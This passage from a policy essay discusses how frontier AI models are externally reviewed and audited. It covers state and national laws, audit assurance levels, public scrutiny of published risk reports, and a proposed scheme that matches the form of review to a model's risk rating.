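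China comes closest to requiring approval. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion have had to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. National guidance lists many risks they should test for, from discrimination to content that offends "core socialist values". This gives the state power over a model's social effects, but it also lets officials suppress answers they dislike, which is the strongest reason to be wary of a general licence for chat models. A veto is easier to defend when the law names a specific harm, such as dangerous medical advice, and the developer can challenge the decision in court.

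### American states, Congress and a voluntary accord

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any. As introduced in 2025, another California bill, SB 813, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. A third, AB 1405, proposed a public register of AI auditors, with standards of conduct and a way to report misconduct.

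The original version of SB 813 would have given developers a strong incentive to seek review. But certifiers might have competed for clients by being lenient, and an injured patient could have found it harder to sue because a body chosen by the developer had approved the model. A register is more modest and carries less risk, and it would at least let the public see when several of an auditor's clients had run into trouble.

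Illinois will require audits of frontier developers from 2028. A federal law could override such rules before they have much effect. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order directing his administration to challenge state AI laws in court and to propose a national framework, though the order can't repeal state laws by itself.

A draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress, which leaked in 2026, shows why the details of such a framework matter. Thezvi calls it a variation on the proposed Frontier Act, stronger in some respects and weaker in others, and doubts that it would have been better than passing nothing, because it would have displaced so much state law. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, objected that it also set an extremely high bar for the government to block a model. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, but defended its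 overall record. A national audit rule would spare companies from preparing several versions of the same report. That benefit would not justify a rule that covered only catastrophes and stopped states from reviewing harm to patients or job applicants.

For now, the White House prefers voluntary commitments. In September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. Courts cannot enforce the accord. An auditor appointed under it might still do useful work, but the company would face no legal penalty for ignoring the findings.

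### How much assurance a review gives

An "audit" can mean two days of reading documents or months inside a company. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues propose four levels to distinguish such cases. At Level 1, outsiders examine particular systems with limited time and access, much as the better evaluators do now. Higher levels give auditors more time and more of the company's private information. Level 4 would be continuous and strong enough to catch a company trying to deceive the auditor, so that countries that distrust each other could rely on it in a treaty. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a minimum for frontier developers and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

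They also include social effects such as addiction to AI, which most schemes for catastrophic risk leave out. But their levels measure confidence in a finding and don't provide the missing standard for judging it. An auditor could be nearly certain that 3% of users show signs of dependence and still have no agreed basis for calling that a failure.

A published review should state its level. METR's October review relied on one document and its November assessment relied on 11 weeks of data and interviews, but a press release could describe both as independent review by METR.

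### Publication as review by the public

When a company publishes an assessment, people it would never have thought to invite can examine it. A nurse, for example, may notice that a test of medical advice contains no questions from people who already take several drugs. These reviewers don't have to be paid, and the company can't select the ones most likely to be favorable.

An outside reviewer first has to find the relevant page, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 runs to 186 pages. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, most coverage led with the company's decision to raise its estimate of misalignment risk from very low to low. The Next Web considered another disclosure more serious. For 11 months, filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons did not run on conversations with contractors. Anthropic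 published this itself, yet few readers seem to have noticed. METR reviewed the report twice, but its reviews covered other sections. The report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, which may catch errors but can hardly count as an outside opinion.

Companies have also been publishing less. The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The criteria and the set of companies changed between the two editions, so part of the fall may reflect a harder test. Companies scored low on disclosing how people use their models and are affected by them. This hinders public review, because outsiders need that information to check claims about social harm.

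A developer could make its assessments easier to check by starting each one with a two-page summary. The summary should list every rating, the number it is based on, the biggest disagreement with a reviewer and anything that went wrong since the last edition. The developer should also publish the data in a form that researchers can use, with private details removed, and answer serious criticism by a stated date.

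### Matching the review to the rating

Heavy review of every update would use up the few qualified people on trivial changes. The developer of the warm model could set the form of review by the risk rating:

| Rating before review | Form of review | Who chooses the reviewer | Effect on the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Publication, plus an outside check of a random sample | The board committee | None, unless the check changes the rating |
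| Medium | Published commentary within 30 days, with no company veto | The board committee, from a list that outsiders have approved | The company answers in writing |
| High | Audit against the acceptance rule, before full release | An independent body that assigns auditors | The release waits until the company has fixed any failure |
| Very high, or grave and irreversible | Audit, then consultation with a regulator | The law | The regulator can impose conditions or refuse |
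| Not rated | Commentary on the missing evidence and the plan to get it | The board committee | Limited release at most, with an end date |

The last two columns would require new laws in some places. No regulator is now responsible for approving a chat model's medical advice in general, and a developer can't give an agency legal powers. The developer can promise to notify the health regulator and wait a fixed time for a reply.

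The scheme also gives the company a reason to rate risks too low, since a low rating brings the lightest review. The random sample is meant to discourage this. Suppose the company rates 40 assessments as low in a year and four of them should have been higher. A reviewer who rechecks eight has about a 61% chance of catching at least one of the four, and one who rechecks 16 has about an 88% chance. If the reviewer finds a rating that no careful person could have given, the company should pay for all 40 to be reviewed again.

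The warm model would need an audit, because the estimates for its medical advice exceed the company's limit. A doctor and someone who understands model testing should do the audit together, with access to the finished product and the logs. Emotional dependence is still unrated, so a psychologist should publish comments on the proposed three-month study before it begins. The company can then still change the study if the psychologist thinks three months is too short to show dependence.
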